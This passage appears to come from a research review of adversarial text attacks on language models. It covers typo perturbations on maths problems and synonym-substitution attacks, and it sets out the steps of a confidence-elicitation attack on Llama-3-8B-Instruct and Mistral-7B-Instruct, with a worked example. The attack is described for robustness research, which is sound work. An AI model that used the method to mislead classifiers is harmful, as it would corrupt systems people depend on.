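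A misspelling can resemble a rare word because it breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces, but the number of pieces isn't what matters most. On 100 maths problems, swapping adjacent letters cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 95% to 79%. Character confusions typical of scanned text broke up even more words, yet accuracy was still 91%. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because scanning errors leave pieces the model has seen before, whereas swapped letters leave unfamiliar ones.

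But the maths results also have a simpler cause, which is that some of the letter swaps changed numbers. When they did, the models went from right to wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise. A number with two digits swapped is a different number, so the original answer may no longer be correct. Synonym attacks don't normally change numbers, and they insert correctly spelt words, so these losses are weak evidence of how much harm such attacks could do.

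### Synonym attacks on instruction-following models

Attacks on instruction-following models date back to at least 2023, when the PromptRobust benchmark altered the instructions in prompts. According to a summary by Kostić and colleagues, changing words did more damage than changing characters or whole sentences.

Later attacks had to overcome a practical obstacle. TextFooler and PWWS need the model's confidence after every swap, but many commercial models return only text. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, get round this by asking the model how sure it is. Their attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct works as follows:

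1. Ask the model for several guesses at the label (20 for SST-2 and AG News), then ask it to rate its confidence in each from "lowest" to "highest".
2. Turn the guesses into a probability. Each guess earns its label one point, plus one to five points for the stated confidence, and a label's share of all the points serves as its probability.
3. Pick up to five words in the text at random and find synonyms for each in counter-fitted embeddings.
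4. Try the synonyms one at a time. Keep a swap if it lowers the probability of the correct label, and stop when the label changes.

Suppose the model guesses "positive" 15 times with high confidence (four points) and "negative" five times with low confidence (two points). Each guess counts for one point plus its confidence points, so "positive" gets 15 × 5 = 75 points and "negative" gets 5 × 3 = 15. The estimated probability of "positive" is therefore 75/90, or 83%, ignoring a small constant in the full formula. The attack keeps a word swap, such as "utilize" for "use", if it lowers this probability.

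Formento and colleagues report that this attack succeeded more often, and with fewer queries, than the best earlier attack that sees only labels. Synonym swaps can therefore still mislead models about 60 times the size of BERT. The evaluation covers success rates, similarity of meaning and perplexity, but not word frequency, so it is unknown whether rarity helps the swaps succeed. A rise in perplexity would show only that the altered text had become less predictable, which could result from either rare words or awkward phrasing.

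No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attacked a large language model with synonyms and recorded how common the substitutes were. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts synonym attacks to lower the confidence a model states, but does not appear to record how common the synonyms are. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Flan-T5, an instruction-following model with only 250 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million.

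The missing experiment would be a small extension of existing ones. Researchers could repeat Lu and colleagues' comparison using the attack by Formento and colleagues, with one list of rarer substitutes and one of more common substitutes that people had judged equally close in meaning to the original words. OLMo would be a good victim model because its training data are public, so researchers could count how often each word appeared in them. Random swaps from each list would show how much of any difference comes from the words themselves and how much from the attack's search.
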